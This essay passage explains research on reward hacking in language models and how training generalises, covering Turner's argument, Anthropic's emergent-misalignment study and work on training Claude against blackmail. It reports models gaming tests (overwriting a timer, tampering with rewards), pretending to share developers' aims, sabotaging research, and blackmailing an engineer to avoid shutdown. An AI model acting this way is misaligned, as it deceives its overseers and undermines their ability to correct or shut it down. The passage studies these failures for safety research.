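Language models often exploit flaws in their tasks, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects. Turner's follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), argues that this isn't evidence that the models optimise for reward, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without valuing the reward for passing. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to modify its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

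Turner also withdrew one of the original 2022 arguments, which assumed that agents develop other goals before they learn what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so their first reinforcement learning updates could already reinforce reasoning about how to get it. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express that goal, a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how people write about AI.

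One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 are already reward optimisers in a weak sense, because they try to "solve the task" but interpret the task as something closer to what the tests reward than to what people intended. Another pointed to a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer instead. Whether this counts as seeking reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or just one of its inputs.

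How developers can prevent cheating depends on the model's goal. If the goal is the reward signal itself, developers have to protect the computer that stores it. That protection does little to stop a model whose only goal is to pass the test, because such a model can cheat without touching that computer.

### What the guarantees leave out

Uesato and colleagues define incentives by the behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to produce. They explicitly set generalisation aside and restrict their theory to the tabular setting, where the agent learns separately about each state. They show that decoupling removes corruption from the expected policy-gradient update for any network, but they don't show what else that update will change.

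They suggest linear models as a natural place to start studying generalisation, and a small constructed example shows why. Describe each situation s by a list of features φ(s), and let the model's tendency to cheat there be φ(s)·θ, the sum of the features multiplied by their parameters. An update that rewards cheating in situation A adds cφ(A) to the parameters, where c is a positive number. In any other situation B, the tendency to cheat then changes by

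c φ(A)·φ(B)

Suppose the first feature is 1 for programming tasks and the second is 1 for tasks with a weak check. A programming task with a weak check is (1, 1), and an essay with a weak check is (0, 1). Rewarding cheating on the programming task raises the tendency to cheat there by 2c and on the essay by c, even if training never includes an essay. In a table, no two situations share a feature, so the tendency to cheat on the essay would not change.

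An engineer who examined every reward in this example would find none for cheating on essays. Uesato and colleagues similarly ask whether an agent can still have tampering incentives when good checks prevented tampering throughout training. They also think it would be desirable to analyse the trained models themselves, but say that whether this is feasible is an open problem.

### Behaviour that training never rewarded

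Experiments on language models have found much broader spillovers. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also attempted sabotage, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims, though the programming tasks didn't reward these other behaviors.

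Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore generalise differently depending on how training presents it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour, so that it appears only when the context triggers it.

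Good behaviour can spread too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

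| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma refuses the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same, without a final rewrite of the advice | 3 million | 19% |

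The first two sets of examples show the same choice, but the set with fuller reasoning worked far better. Because this was supervised training, the updates made the written explanations more likely as well as the choice. Describing the incentive as "refuse the unethical option" would leave out the explanations. The final rewrite, in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, mattered just as much.

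The advice examples were much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader assessment. Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved the test scores without comparable gains elsewhere, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have overestimated the improvement.

In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

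### What comparing checkpoints can show

Developers can find out when a behaviour develops by saving copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and giving each the same test. Let M(θ) be how often the model with parameters θ shows the behaviour. If two checkpoints are close together and differ by Δθ, the change in the behaviour is approximately

ΔM ≈ ∇M(θ)·Δθ

If a behaviour is more common in a test at a later checkpoint, and the rise is too large to be chance, the updates between the checkpoints caused that rise. A series of checkpoints can also show whether the behaviour is still becoming more common when training ends or was only temporary, provided the checkpoints are close enough together. Wu and Tang's programming models went through two periods of tampering with a mostly honest period between them, and engineers who tested the models only during the honest period would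 have missed the tampering.

But Δθ combines the effects of every source of training data. If cheating rises by 3 percentage points, programming tasks might have added 5 while safety conversations subtracted 2, or the conversations might have added all 3. The checkpoints would look the same in both cases. To identify the source, developers can retrain from an earlier checkpoint without one set of tasks. Even if this shows that those tasks increase cheating, they may reward it directly or strengthen something else that leads to it. To tell which, developers would have to check whether cheating earned more reward than honest work on those tasks.

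Kutasov and colleagues used checkpoints to investigate why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally encouraged it, that it was a side effect of other training, or that safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. They took four versions of a smaller model, three of them already trained on documents about Claude's principles, and tracked all four through reinforcement learning. Behaviour improved even in the version without those documents, and the other three continued to behave better than it did. They took this as evidence against the first two explanations.

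The result is stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second. The experiment used reinforcement learning only on tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it couldn't show whether training on programming or other skills had encouraged blackmail. Other findings support the third explanation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. To test a suspected training task, Kutasov and colleagues recommend comparing training runs with and without it.
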